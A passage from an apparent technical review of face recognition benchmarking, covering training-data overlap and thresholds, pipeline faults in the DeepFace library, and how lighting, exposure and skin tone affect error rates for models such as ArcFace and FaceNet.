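Part of the increase comes from genuine pairs, which score lower among the remaining people. The rest comes from impostor pairs, which determine the threshold. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring millionth of these pairs. Training teaches the model to tell apart the people in its data who look most alike, so a test full of training subjects has few very high impostor scores, and its threshold is too low.

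For most impostor pairs, having been in the training data makes little difference to the score. The 99.9th percentile was 0.149 for flagged people and 0.150 for the others. The two groups differ more among the highest-scoring pairs. Removing the flagged people raised the threshold only from 0.195 to 0.205 at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but from 0.339 to 0.527 at 1 in a million.

The two effects multiply. At a threshold of 0.339, set for a false match rate of 1 in a million, the FNMR was 1.38% for everyone and 4.72% for the remaining people, 3.42 times as high. Raising the threshold to 0.527, to return the false match rate to 1 in a million for the remaining people, increased their FNMR to 19.14%, another factor of 4.06. An operator who kept the threshold at 0.339 would avoid the second increase but would get more false matches among strangers than intended.

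### What else could explain the increase?

The random groups rule out test size as the explanation, but the remaining people may differ from those removed in ways other than being absent from WebFace. The audit can miss people whose photographs are poor or mislabelled, so they may be over-represented in the cleaned test. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) found that MS1MV3 still contains cartoons, bad crops and people split between labels. When one person has two labels, a test counts comparisons across those labels as impostor pairs, and their high scores push the threshold up.

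Dai and colleagues merged pairs of labels with a similarity above 0.70. They found 2,357 such pairs in the full set and 603 among the people left after the audit. As a share of all possible pairs, duplicates were about 20 times as common in the smaller group. That group's threshold at 1 in a million depends on only about 51 pairs of people, so a few dozen missed duplicates scoring between 0.53 and 0.70 could account for much of the shift. This objection is weaker at 1 in 10,000, where the threshold barely moved.

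The choice of photographs also has a very large effect. In a reverse test, Dai and colleagues took an ArcFace network trained on MS1MV3 and tested it on 150,000 WebFace people whom their audit had not found in MS1MV3. The FNMR at 1 in a million was 18.52% with four random photographs per person, and 0.85% with the first four in each person's folder, which tend to be more alike. So a network can do well on people outside its training data, even at a strict threshold, if the photographs are similar enough.

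The audit is imprecise. An annotator checked 100 of the 510 flags on IJB-C but could judge only 58, because many of the matched training images were blank or badly blurred. The annotator confirmed 40 of the 58, or 69.2% after weighting for how the sample was drawn, which suggests about 9.9% of IJB-C's subjects are really in WebFace42M. The check did not cover the MS1MV3 flags behind the 13.9-fold increase.

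### Why both findings can be right

Wu and colleagues kept the test pairs fixed and changed the training data, so their result isolates the effect of training on the test subjects. Dai and colleagues tested the same networks on different groups of people, so their increase also includes the effects of every other difference between the groups. They measured it on MS1MV3 with WebFace-trained networks, so it can't be applied to LFW or to an ArcFace model trained on MS1MV2.

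Even without these differences, average accuracy would show little of the effect. LFW has only 3,000 impostor pairs, so its threshold depends on scores in the range where training identities and strangers hardly differ. Accuracy also averages false matches and false non-matches. In a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, the 3.6-fold increase at 1 in 10,000 would lower accuracy by 0.6 points, while the increase at 1 in a million would lower it by 8.9. In Wu and colleagues' follow-up, LFW scores were nearly the same with less overlap. Five methods scored 99.77% to 99.82% when trained on a WebFace subset with less overlap, and 99.78% to 99.82% when trained on MS1MV2.

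### How many independent comparisons does IJB-C contain?

IJB-C's 15.6 million impostor comparisons involve only 3,531 people. Someone with a common type of face may produce false matches with many others, so these errors are not independent.

Dai and colleagues estimated how many independent comparisons would be equally informative. With N independent comparisons and a false match rate p, the variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/N. They measured the actual variance by repeatedly resampling the subjects, and solved for N:

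| False match rate | Effective comparisons | Expected independent false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.21 million | 121 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.54 million | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 2.70 million | 2.7 |

IJB-C can support results at 1 in 10,000 under the rule of thirty and at 1 in 100,000 under the looser rule of ten. The ArcFace result that Deng and colleagues published is at 1 in 10,000, so it meets both rules. Researchers also routinely publish results at 1 in a million, which meet neither rule.

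The same dependence affects thresholds that operators set by counting impostor pairs from their own collections. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, tested this method on six benchmarks and found actual false match rates up to 2.87 times the target.

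## How do the four models score when run from a public library?

The DeepFace library can compare two photographs with a single line of code, so many researchers use it to test face recognition models. The scores they get are well below the published ones, even on LFW. FaceNet's published accuracy on LFW is 99.63%, but a 2025 comparison using the library measured 94.07%, or 16 times as many errors. Most of the gap seems to come from the way the library finds, crops and prepares faces, so these scores are weak evidence about the models themselves.

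### Scores on five datasets

Zhalgas, Amirgaliyev and Sovet (2025), in *Robust Face Recognition Under Challenging Conditions*, tested FaceNet, ArcFace, OpenFace and SFace, a 2021 model whose loss is meant to keep training from fitting poor images too closely. Besides LFW, they used Cross-Pose LFW, which pairs photographs taken from different angles, Cross-Age LFW and AgeDB-30, which pair photographs taken years apart, and QMUL-SurvFace, which contains small, blurred faces from surveillance cameras. They measured these AUCs:

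| Test set | FaceNet | ArcFace | SFace | OpenFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.927 | 0.814 |
| AgeDB-30 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.888 | 0.569 |
| Cross-Age LFW | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Cross-Pose LFW | 0.741 | 0.689 | 0.604 | 0.535 |
| QMUL-SurvFace | 0.637 | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.627 |

All four models did worse with changes of angle than with changes of age, and OpenFace's AUC of 0.535 on Cross-Pose LFW is close to guessing. Accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 94.07% on LFW to 68.37% on Cross-Pose LFW for FaceNet and from 92.90% to 64.58% for ArcFace. These accuracies were measured at the threshold that gives the equal error rate, where the false match and false non-match rates are the same, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the low scores. The AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, are low too.

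VGG-Face was not part of this comparison, but Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *FairDeFace*, ran it through the same library. They were studying software that alters photographs to hide people's identities, and wanted the strongest recognition model to play the attacker. They tested the models on three datasets balanced by race and one balanced by sex, and then on LFW:

| Model | AUC, four demographic datasets | AUC, LFW | Genuine pairs accepted on LFW at a 5% FMR |
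|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.91 | 0.98 | 96% |
| FaceNet | 0.90 | 0.98 | 96% |
| VGG-Face | 0.87 | 0.96 | 84% |
| OpenFace | 0.67 | 0.67 | 29% |

The demographic test is harder than LFW, partly because both people in an impostor pair come from the same group, but the results still surprised Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues. The models accepted too few genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%, so the researchers reported results on the demographic datasets at 10%. At that rate, ArcFace accepted 84% of genuine pairs, whereas its creators had reported 95.6% on IJB-C at 0.01%. The researchers suspected that both their choice of datasets and the library's implementation of the models contributed to the low scores.

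OpenFace's low scores suggest a problem with the implementation. Its developers measured an AUC of 0.973 on LFW, against 0.67 here. Its AUC was the same on LFW as on the demographic datasets, which suggests a fault that affects every photograph. If the model were weak only on certain groups of people, it should have done much better on LFW.

### What happens to a photograph inside the library

Sefik Serengil, the library's author, lists the default settings on its home page, *deepface*. A developer who changes nothing gets the VGG-Face model, a fast, older face detector from the OpenCV toolkit, alignment and cosine similarity. Serengil also warns that scores may differ from those in the original studies because the library uses different detection and normalisation, and re-implemented weights.

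The library does not align faces as fully as the models need. Serengil and Özpınar (2024) explain in *A Benchmark of Facial Recognition Pipelines and Co-Usability Performances of Modules* that the software rotates the face until the eyes are level, then adds black borders to bring the crop to the model's input size without stretching it. These steps do not put the eyes at the fixed positions they had in the model's training images.

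Those positions differ between models. De Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues (2022), in *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, placed the eyes 81 pixels apart in FaceNet's 160-pixel crop, about half its width, and 36 pixels apart in ArcFace's 112-pixel crop, about a third. A detector's box that suits one model will therefore be too tight or too loose for the other. Neither ArcFace's paper nor its code explained the alignment clearly, so the researchers estimated the correct positions from six sample pictures in the project's code repository.

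The software must also scale the pixel values the same way the model's developers did in training. For example, a brightness of 200 out of 255 becomes 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 but 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. A network given the wrong scale still returns an embedding without an error message. None of these tests varied the scaling on its own, so how much of the gap it explains is unknown.

### Different weights explain part of the gap

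Some of the published figures were obtained with different weights from those in the library. The library's FaceNet is David Sandberg's version. According to Idiap's figure, its LFW accuracy is within half a point of Google's, so the change of weights explains little of the drop to 94.07%. The library's ArcFace weights come from Leon Garse, a programmer who retrained the model for the Keras framework.

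For VGG-Face, the library uses Oxford's own weights, converted. Serengil and Özpınar measured 96.7% at best, about six pairs in 1,000 below the released network's 97.27%, and that gap could be due to chance. They compared their result with a published 98.9%, but that figure is for the version with metric learning.

The same explanation does not work for OpenFace. Serengil and Özpınar got 78.7% at best, against a published 92.9%, and blamed the gap on the lack of original weights. But Carnegie Mellon released its weights, and Serengil and Özpınar themselves write that the library uses a converted copy. A fault in the conversion, the crop or the pixel scaling is a more likely cause. SFace also reached only 93.0%, against a published 99.5%, even though the library runs a converted copy of its creators' public weights.

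### How much the detector and alignment matter

Serengil and Özpınar tested every combination of nine models, six detectors (plus no detector), three distance measures, and alignment on or off. They ran all 378 combinations on a separate LFW test set of 1,000 pairs. The table shows some of the accuracies with cosine similarity, in per cent. FaceNet here is the version that represents each face with 128 numbers.

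| Detector and alignment | FaceNet | VGG-Face | ArcFace | SFace | OpenFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace, on | 96.4 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| RetinaFace, off | 95.9 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 70.8 |
| MediaPipe, on | 90.6 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 75.4 | 78.7 |
| OpenCV, on (the default) | 84.9 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 66.2 |
| OpenCV, off | 92.9 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 71.1 |
| No detector | 67.6 | 90.6 | 54.8 | 83.4 | 57.4 |

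With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 96% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance, but the large ones are far too big for that. ArcFace scored 96.6% with RetinaFace, a modern neural detector, and 84.6% with the default detector. Without a detector, the network received the whole photograph, with the face filling only part of it. ArcFace then did little better than guessing, while VGG-Face still scored 90.6%, so the models differ greatly in how much they depend on the face being cropped first.

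By default, the library uses the OpenCV detector with alignment on, but alignment increased VGG-Face's errors with this detector from 42 to 128. OpenCV locates the eyes imprecisely, so the library often rotates the face by the wrong angle. Serengil and Özpınar recommend leaving alignment off with this detector. Later versions may handle this better. Serengil's page now lists an accuracy gain from alignment of up to 6%, compared with 17% in the 2024 paper.

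ArcFace misjudged 34 pairs with the RetinaFace detector and alignment on, but it misjudged only three pairs with each of three dependable detectors and all three distance measures. The same weights therefore judged at least 31 of the 34 pairs correctly under some other setting. This slightly overstates how many errors were due to the pipeline, since a pair close to the threshold can switch sides by chance. FaceNet with 512 numbers, the best model in the benchmark at 98.4%, misjudged 16 pairs in its best run and six in every run. Most of the persistent errors across the models were genuine pairs, often with sunglasses, caps or a difference in age or expression.

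ArcFace weights can do much better in a pipeline that suits them. Dai and colleagues downloaded an ArcFace network trained on Glint360K and reproduced its published LFW accuracy of 99.82%, or about 11 errors in 6,000 pairs. The library's best rate for ArcFace would give about 200 errors in the same number of pairs. The two networks differ in size and training data, so the pipeline may not account for the whole difference. But the published LFW accuracies of ArcFace networks differ by only a few tenths of a point, while the gap between these two results is more than three points.

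The 2025 comparison does not report which detector, alignment setting or version of FaceNet it used (the library has two). Each of its four LFW accuracies falls within the range that Serengil and Özpınar got for that model by changing only the settings. This range was 54.8% to 96.6% for ArcFace and 57.4% to 78.7% for OpenFace.

### Faces that the detector misses

Most face datasets have already been through a detector, and some contain only tightly cropped faces. A second detector can fail on these crops because detectors are generally built for images with some background around the face. On BFW, one of the demographic datasets in *FairDeFace*, the detector MTCNN found nearly all the faces, but RetinaFace found 28% and SSD found almost none. Both RetinaFace and SSD found almost every face in the other three datasets. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues attribute the failures to BFW's poor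 image quality, though tight cropping could have the same effect.

By default, the library stops with an error when it finds no face, and the tester must decide what to do with the pair. When a reader of Serengil's tutorial *Labeled Faces in the Wild for Face Recognition* (2020) got this error on an LFW pair, Serengil told them to follow the suggestion in the error message and switch off a setting called enforce_detection. The library then treats the whole picture as the face. A tester can also drop the pair. Forcing pairs through lowers the score, as the "no detector" row shows, while dropping them usually raises it, because faces that are hard to detect also tend to be hard to recognise.

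Zhalgas and colleagues may have left many pairs out of their tests. They report 528 false matches and 525 false non-matches for FaceNet on Cross-Pose LFW. At an accuracy of 68.37%, those 1,053 errors correspond to about 3,330 pairs, but the full test has 6,000. The same calculation for FaceNet on LFW gives about 4,570 pairs. If the pairs are missing because face detection failed, the results exclude many of the hardest photographs, and the models would have scored even lower on the full tests. Or the researchers may have chosen to test a smaller sample.

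When a detector found more than one face in a picture, Serengil and Özpınar compared every face in that picture with every face in the other and used the closest pair. This helps match pictures of the same person, but it also gives pictures of different people more chances to produce a false match.

### Which findings of the 2025 comparison hold up?

Some error counts in the 2025 paper are inconsistent with its other results. On LFW, the counts and accuracies imply about 4,570 pairs for FaceNet, 4,590 for ArcFace and 5,040 for SFace, but these totals should be equal if all the models were tested on the same pairs. For OpenFace on AgeDB-30, the paper reports 1,396 false matches among 2,760 impostor pairs, a rate of 50.6%, but its table gives an equal error rate of 45.6%. SFace has almost the same number of correct decisions on LFW (4,340) as on QMUL-SurvFace (4,294), despite accuracies of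 86% and 65%, so the QMUL-SurvFace test must have had about 1,600 more pairs.

Some of the text also contradicts the tables. Zhalgas and colleagues write that FaceNet beat ArcFace by an average of 12.7% on LFW and Cross-Age LFW, but the two models' accuracies differ by 1.2 and 2.6 points. They also wrongly attribute OpenFace's low scores to its "hand-crafted features". OpenFace learned its features from photographs, as FaceNet did.

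The library's version of OpenFace ranks low on the other four datasets, which agrees with the two other studies. This ranking cannot be used to judge the model that Carnegie Mellon released. The finding that changes of pose are harder than changes of age is also plausible, since it holds for all four models. The size of the difference is uncertain, because side views make detection and alignment harder as well as recognition.

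FaceNet's lead over ArcFace is unreliable. Changing the detector can move ArcFace's accuracy by 12 points, several times the lead, and ArcFace was slightly ahead on the demographic datasets in *FairDeFace*. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues compared the models without a detector, using eye positions marked by hand. They set each threshold for a false match rate of 0.1% on one group of people and tested it on another. On pictures from phones and laptops, ArcFace rejected fewer than 0.2% of genuine pairs and Sandberg's FaceNet rejected about 2%. On close-range surveillance images, ArcFace rejected none and FaceNet rejected 20.9%. They used InsightFace's own ArcFace network, not the retrained one in the library.

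SFace's lead on QMUL-SurvFace, 0.708 against 0.637 for FaceNet, is too large to be chance in a test with thousands of pairs, but it may depend on the pipeline. FaceNet's threshold at the equal error rate was a distance of about 0.40 on this dataset, compared with 1.17 to 1.24 on the other four. If these are distances between embeddings of length 1, as the values suggest, 0.40 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.92, and about 40% of the impostor pairs were more similar than that. FaceNet was giving very similar embeddings to many different people. Blur could cause this, but so could a fault in how the pipeline prepares very small images. SFace's threshold hardly changed between datasets. Its advantage on surveillance images is worth testing in another pipeline, but one dataset is not enough to recommend it.

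### Telling a broken pipeline from a weak model

A tester can detect a broken pipeline by running a model on LFW and comparing the result with the published accuracy of the same weights. For Sandberg's FaceNet, that means his own figure, not Google's. Because the weights and the pairs are the same, sampling chance can't explain a gap. The tester should score every pair, including those in which the detector found no face. The library's OpenFace clearly fails this check, with an AUC of 0.67 or 0.81 compared with the 0.973 its developers measured. Its scores on faces of different ages or races therefore can't show how well the original model handles them.

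A pipeline that passes on LFW may still fail on harder photographs, where the detector has more difficulty. To check for this, the tester can take a few hundred random pairs from the harder set, mark the eyes by hand, crop each face to the positions the model expects and score the pairs again. The sample should include pairs that the pipeline originally judged correctly. Otherwise, the tester will count pairs that become right by luck as repairs and miss any that become wrong.

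If the error rate falls sharply, detection and alignment were causing much of the error. If it stays high, the model is weak on such photographs, or the photographs contain too little information. For example, De Freitas Pereira and colleagues found that even with hand-marked eyes, ArcFace rejected about 65% of genuine pairs when the surveillance camera was so far away that the face was only about 20 pixels high.

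## What does lighting do to the error rate?

Moderate changes in lighting add few errors when the model is good, but strong shadows, heavy overexposure and near darkness can add many. In one test, ArcFace failed to match 1% of same-person pairs in their original lighting and 27.5% after software lit one face in each pair from below. Most such figures come from photographs that were edited or taken under controlled lamps, because few researchers have measured recognition errors in real darkness.

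### Four different problems

A dim image is noisy because the sensor collected few photons. A pixel that receives N photons on average varies by about √N, so the noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise along with the face. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs a moving face. Noise and blur both make faces harder to detect and lower the similarity score between two images of the same person.

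Overexposure erases detail in the brightest parts of a face. Brightness in an ordinary digital photograph runs from 0 to 255, and anything too bright for that scale is recorded as 255. If a forehead and a cheek are both too bright, they turn the same white even if one was brighter, and darkening the picture later can't restore the difference.

Light from one side can put half the face in shadow even when the average brightness is normal. It also creates edges, such as the outline of the nose's shadow, that are not part of the face. Landmarks in the shadow are harder to locate, so the software may crop the face wrongly.

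When two photographs are lit differently, such as a flash photograph and a selfie taken by a window, their embeddings lie further apart because they carry traces of the lighting. This can happen even if both photographs are clear. The added distance lowers the similarity scores of genuine pairs, which causes missed matches. It also lowers the scores of impostor pairs, so false matches become rarer.

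If both photographs have the same lighting fault, impostor scores can rise instead. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) shows two people whose similarity score is 0.005 in well-exposed photographs and 0.339 in dark ones, where the darkness hides much of the detail that distinguishes them.

### VGG-Face under lamps at different angles

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition*, Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel (2016) tested VGG-Face on two collections of photographs taken under controlled lighting. They used 21 frontal photographs of each of 68 people from one of the collections, CMU PIE. They put one evenly lit photograph of each person in a gallery and used the other 20 as probes to match against it. VGG-Face ranked the right person first for 92.9% of the probes.

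Extended Yale B has more extreme lighting. It shows 38 people under 64 lamp positions, and the gallery held the seven photographs of each person in which the lamp was within 12° of the camera's line of sight. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel also repeated the two hardest tests after preprocessing the images to even out the lighting and raise the contrast:

| Angle between lamp and camera | Right person first | After preprocessing |
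|---|---|---|
| 20–25° | 100% | – |
| 35–50° | 92.3% | – |
| 60–77° | 52.4% | 75.6% |
| More than 77° | 18.3% | 76.3% |

In the last row, VGG-Face correctly identified 132 of 722 photographs before preprocessing and 551 after. Preprocessing can't add information about a face, so most of the shadowed photographs must already have contained enough detail to identify the person, but the model had not learned to use it. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel attribute this to the model's training photographs, which were mostly well-lit pictures of celebrities.

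They also tested a much smaller network, Lightened CNN, which scores 98.13% on LFW, less than one percentage point below VGG-Face's published figure, but identified only 20.5% of the probes on CMU PIE. Part of that gap may come from a crop that did not suit the network, but the result still shows that an LFW score is a poor guide to accuracy under strong changes in lighting.

### ArcFace on relit faces

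Collections like these contain few people. Varkarakis, Yao and Corcoran (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Neural Face Authentication in the Wild*, therefore used a neural network to add directional light to CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 high-quality face images. They tested an ArcFace network released by its developers on about 31,000 genuine pairs and as many impostor pairs, and relit one photograph in each pair. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the network missed the following shares of genuine pairs:

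| Direction of the added light | False non-match rate |
|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 1% |
| Above | 7.5% |
| Right | 14% |
| Left | 15% |
| Below | 27.5% |

Light from above did the least harm, perhaps because sunlight and ceiling lamps make it common in training photographs.

Varkarakis and colleagues then retrained the network on 97,850 images of other people, one fifth with the original lighting and the rest lit from the four directions. The retrained network missed fewer than 5% of genuine pairs in every test, including those with light from the four diagonal directions, such as bottom left, which were not in the retraining data. So training can correct much of the weakness to directional light.

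However, the same relighting software produced both the retraining and the test images, so the network may have adapted partly to traces left by the software. Varkarakis and colleagues also tested the original ArcFace network on two small collections of real photographs, AR (126 people) and Postech01 (103 people), and found no measurable loss from the lighting. They attribute this to the collections' mild lighting and small size. Artificial light may also be harder for ArcFace than real light from the same direction.

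Two features of the test make the losses look smaller than they would be in use. The researchers left out about 6% of the images because the detector failed on at least one version of each. They also calculated the false match rate separately for each lighting direction, which in effect gives each direction its own threshold, whereas an operator uses one threshold for all photographs. Since unequal lighting usually lowers impostor scores as well, a threshold set on well-lit pairs would probably reject more of the relit genuine pairs.

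The 1 in 10,000 operating point is also imprecise here, because it corresponds to only about three false matches among 31,000 impostor pairs. The order of the directions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Exposure and skin tone

Wu, Albiero and colleagues used ArcFace and 127,319 mugshots from the MORPH collection to measure how exposure affects false matches. For each photograph they calculated the average brightness of the facial skin, leaving out areas such as the eyes, lips and beard. They called the darkest 5% of images strongly underexposed, the brightest 5% strongly overexposed, and the middle 70% normal. They used one threshold for everyone, set to give white men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The table gives ArcFace's false matches per 100,000 impostor pairs. A dash means there were fewer than a million pairs.

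| Group | Both normal | Both strongly underexposed | Both strongly overexposed | One underexposed, one overexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10 | – | 26 | 5 |
| White women | 36 | – | 101 | – |
| African American men | 37 | 46 | – | 17 |
| African American women | 327 | 519 | – | 136 |

Within each group, false matches were more common when both photographs were too dark or too bright, and less common when one was dark and the other bright. Wu and colleagues attribute the increase to lost detail, which leaves the network less information for telling people apart. The brightness of a skin pixel differed from the face's average by about 35 levels in normal images, compared with about 25 in the darkest and brightest images.

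Poor exposure affected some groups more than others. Results were best when skin brightness was between 160 and 205. About 60% of the photographs of white people fell in this range, compared with only 24% for African American men and 28% for African American women. The researchers recommend adjusting the light for each person when taking identity photographs.

Exposure explains only a small part of the difference in false matches between groups, though. Even with normal exposure, the false match rate was 34 times as high for African American women as for white men. Within each group, exposure changed the rate less than threefold. The brightness measure also reflects both lighting and skin tone, so a correctly exposed photograph of dark skin can count as underexposed.

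*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) found that genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) in MORPH scored lower on average for white women than for African American women. In about a fifth of the photographs of white women, at least a quarter of the skin pixels were nearly white.

Pangelinan and colleagues then selected pairs of photographs with similar brightness and matched the groups on the brightness difference that remained. The gap between the two groups' scores shrank by 24% with 10,000 pairs per group, and by 47% with the 1,000 pairs most similar in brightness. Both groups' average scores rose, and white women's rose more. Lighting may not be the only reason for these changes, because photographs with the same brightness may also have been taken closer together in time. The percentages measure the distance between score distributions, so they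 do not show how many missed matches better lighting would prevent.

### Eclipse, a test of the hardest exposures

In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (2024), Wu, Tian and colleagues used these findings to build a benchmark called Eclipse. It uses MORPH mugshots, so none of its people appear in the usual web-scraped training sets. Genuine pairs combine a dark photograph with a bright one, which lowers their similarity scores, while impostor pairs combine two dark or two bright photographs, which raises theirs. Eclipse has 6,000 pairs, divided equally among white and African American men and women, and leaves out faces with beards or moustaches.

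The researchers trained five methods on each of three training sets. Accuracy on Eclipse, in per cent, was:

| Method | MS1MV2 | WebFace4M | Glint360K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 81.73 | 83.18 | 84.12 |
| CurricularFace | 82.10 | 82.03 | 83.50 |
| MagFace | 82.67 | 82.47 | 83.83 |
| AdaFace | 82.32 | 82.80 | 83.88 |
| UniFace (a training method, not the software package) | 82.18 | 82.20 | 83.18 |

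The ArcFace network trained on MS1MV2 makes 12 errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs and about 1,100 on Eclipse. All 15 networks do as well on random pairs of MORPH mugshots as on LFW, so Eclipse's use of mugshots does not explain the extra errors.

The 1,100 errors in 6,000 comparisons on Eclipse may not all be due to poor exposure, because the researchers also used a recognition model to score the candidate pairs and kept the most difficult ones. Random pairs therefore differ from Eclipse in both exposure and selection. The researchers did not test the hardest pairs with normal exposure, which would have been a better control. The selection rules clearly affect the scores a great deal. Before the researchers limited how often one photograph could appear, every network scored below 55%.

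Selection also complicates the comparison between groups. The same ArcFace network scored 95.0% on African American men, 93.5% on white men, 73.3% on African American women and 65.3% on white women. The hardest 1,000 genuine pairs came from an initial pool of 7,000 for white women but only 1,808 for African American men, so they were a more extreme selection for white women. This can't fully explain the differences, because the pool for African American women was almost as small as the one for African American men, yet accuracy was 22 points lower.

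The same selection problem affects two companion tests, Hadrian and ND-Twins. Hadrian pairs clean-shaven and fully bearded photographs of the same man, and uses two bearded men for each impostor pair. The 15 networks averaged 92.6% on Hadrian. They averaged 71.6% on ND-Twins, which uses photographs of identical twins from a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but an operator can't use their scores as expected error rates.

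### Simulated lighting in OODFace

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, applied 30 simulated changes to face photographs, each at five levels of severity. They tested 19 downloadable models and three commercial services. On LFW, the FaceNet network started at 99.23% and the ArcFace network at 99.50%. Three of the filters bear on lighting:

| Filter | Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
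|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | FaceNet | 99.18% | 99.03% | 98.47% | 97.70% | 96.60% |
| Brightness | ArcFace | 99.43% | 99.42% | 99.28% | 98.85% | 98.28% |
| Low contrast | FaceNet | 98.93% | 98.47% | 96.85% | 78.67% | 50.27% |
| Low contrast | ArcFace | 99.38% | 99.32% | 99.05% | 94.87% | 71.97% |
| Shot noise | FaceNet | 98.42% | 97.18% | 91.82% | 74.67% | 61.92% |
| Shot noise | ArcFace | 98.92% | 98.00% | 95.95% | 89.40% | 82.82% |

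The brightness filter raises the error rate only slightly, but it probably doesn't test how the models handle dark images. Its settings match those of a widely used filter that lightens the picture at every level by adding a fixed amount to each pixel's brightness.

The contrast filter moves each pixel towards the image's average brightness. At level 5 it keeps only 5% of each pixel's difference from that average, so in a face with an average of 125, values of 50 and 200 become about 121 and 129. FaceNet's accuracy then falls to about chance. AdaFace still scored 98.37% on the same images, so much of the detail must survive. A second ArcFace network, which nearly matched the first on unaltered photographs, scored only 54.67%. Robustness to low contrast therefore depends on a model's particular weights, and the loss function it was trained with is a poor predictor of it.

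Shot noise most closely resembles the noise in a photograph taken in the dark and brightened afterwards. It simulates the random arrival of photons. A white pixel receives about 60 photons at level 1 and three at level 5, so its noise rises from about 13% of the signal to 58%. ArcFace lost far less accuracy than FaceNet under this noise.

Kang and colleagues found and aligned the faces before applying the filters, so these results exclude missed detections. The commercial services had to find the faces themselves in the altered photographs. They rejected an average of 5% to 35% of the low-contrast images and 63% to 94% of those with shot noise across the five levels. A complete pipeline could therefore fail far more often than the table shows.

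The researchers also tried three programs that restore damaged photographs. On noisy images, the programs raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points on average across the models, but ArcFace gained less than two points, and one program lowered its accuracy. On low-contrast images, all three lowered average accuracy, one of them by more than 10 points. An operator should therefore test a restoration program with the chosen recognition model before using it.

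### Artificial ageing in the same benchmark

Kang and colleagues also used a generative model to make faces look younger or older. FaceNet averaged 95.2% over the five levels for both edits, and ArcFace averaged about 96%. They conclude that age harms recognition more than the other changes in appearance they tested.

The editing software probably caused most of that loss. At the mildest level, ArcFace scored between 96.2% and 96.4% on all eight edits of age, expression and head position, and AdaFace scored about 96.8% on each. The loss of three points, or about 180 pairs, hardly depended on the edit, which suggests that the software failed to reproduce some faces properly. Stronger ageing lowered the scores by at most one more point on average.

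As a check, the researchers tested AdaFace and three other models on real photographs from AgeDB and found accuracies similar to those on the edited faces. But all the AgeDB scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used only about 200 pairs. The models may also have failed for different reasons on the real and edited photographs, even though the accuracies were similar.

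### What happens in real darkness?

A filter changes one property of a finished photograph, while real darkness can cause noise, motion blur, colour errors and missed faces all at once. This difference also matters in training. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) reports that software for brightening dark pictures benefited less from training on artificially darkened images without noise than on images with noise added to the sensor's raw data.

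*EventFace* (2026) is one of the few papers to test recognition on faces captured in poor light. It introduces a method for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures, and compares it with an ordinary colour camera. The gallery photographs had normal indoor lighting. With the ordinary camera, the similarity score fell to 0.16 under side light and to 0.04 in near darkness, which is about what two strangers would score. *EventFace* gives no false match rate for these scores, so they can't be converted into error rates.

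Detection may fail before recognition begins. DARK FACE contains 6,000 photographs taken at night in places such as streets and parks. *Striving for Faster and Better* (2025) reports that in the darkest of these images, detectors still missed faces and marked faces where there were none, even after software had brightened the pictures.

*3L-D* (2026) tested enhancement software on photographs of scale-model landscapes at five levels of darkness. The software struggled at the three darkest levels, and *3L-D* warns that results from simpler low-light benchmarks may not transfer to such conditions. The photographs contain no faces, but photographs of faces in the dark have the same shortage of light, and for police body cameras at night, movement and distance are further problems.

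## Does the background of a photograph affect the result?

The background probably has little effect on the similarity score when the software finds the right face and crops it as the model expects, although there are few controlled tests of these models. People can judge 94% of LFW pairs correctly with the faces hidden, so the rest of a photograph holds a good deal of information about who is in it. But the software crops out most of the scene before the four models receive the image, so they get much less of this information.

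The background can still cause errors in three ways. In a busy scene, the detector may miss the face or pick somebody else's. A loose crop includes hair, clothes and scenery in the network's input. Photographs from the same event may share scenery, which can make a test too easy or make two strangers look more alike.

### Finding the right face

If the software picks a bystander's face, the answer can be wrong even when the network works perfectly. If this happened in 2% of photographs, about 4% of genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) would include at least one wrong face, and most of those pairs would fail to match. This would nearly double ArcFace's miss rate on IJB-C, which was 4.4% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

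Serengil and Özpınar compared every face in one photograph with every face in the other. This avoids having to choose one face from each, but it makes a false match more likely. If one photograph has three faces and the other has four, there are 12 comparisons. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match between two groups of strangers is about 12 in 10,000.

LFW can't show how often detectors pick the wrong face in ordinary scenes. Huang and colleagues kept only faces that a detector had already found, and they cropped each photograph around the intended person. Software that picks the most central face will therefore usually be right, even though, as they note, the photographs often have other people in the background.

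### How much of the scene reaches the network

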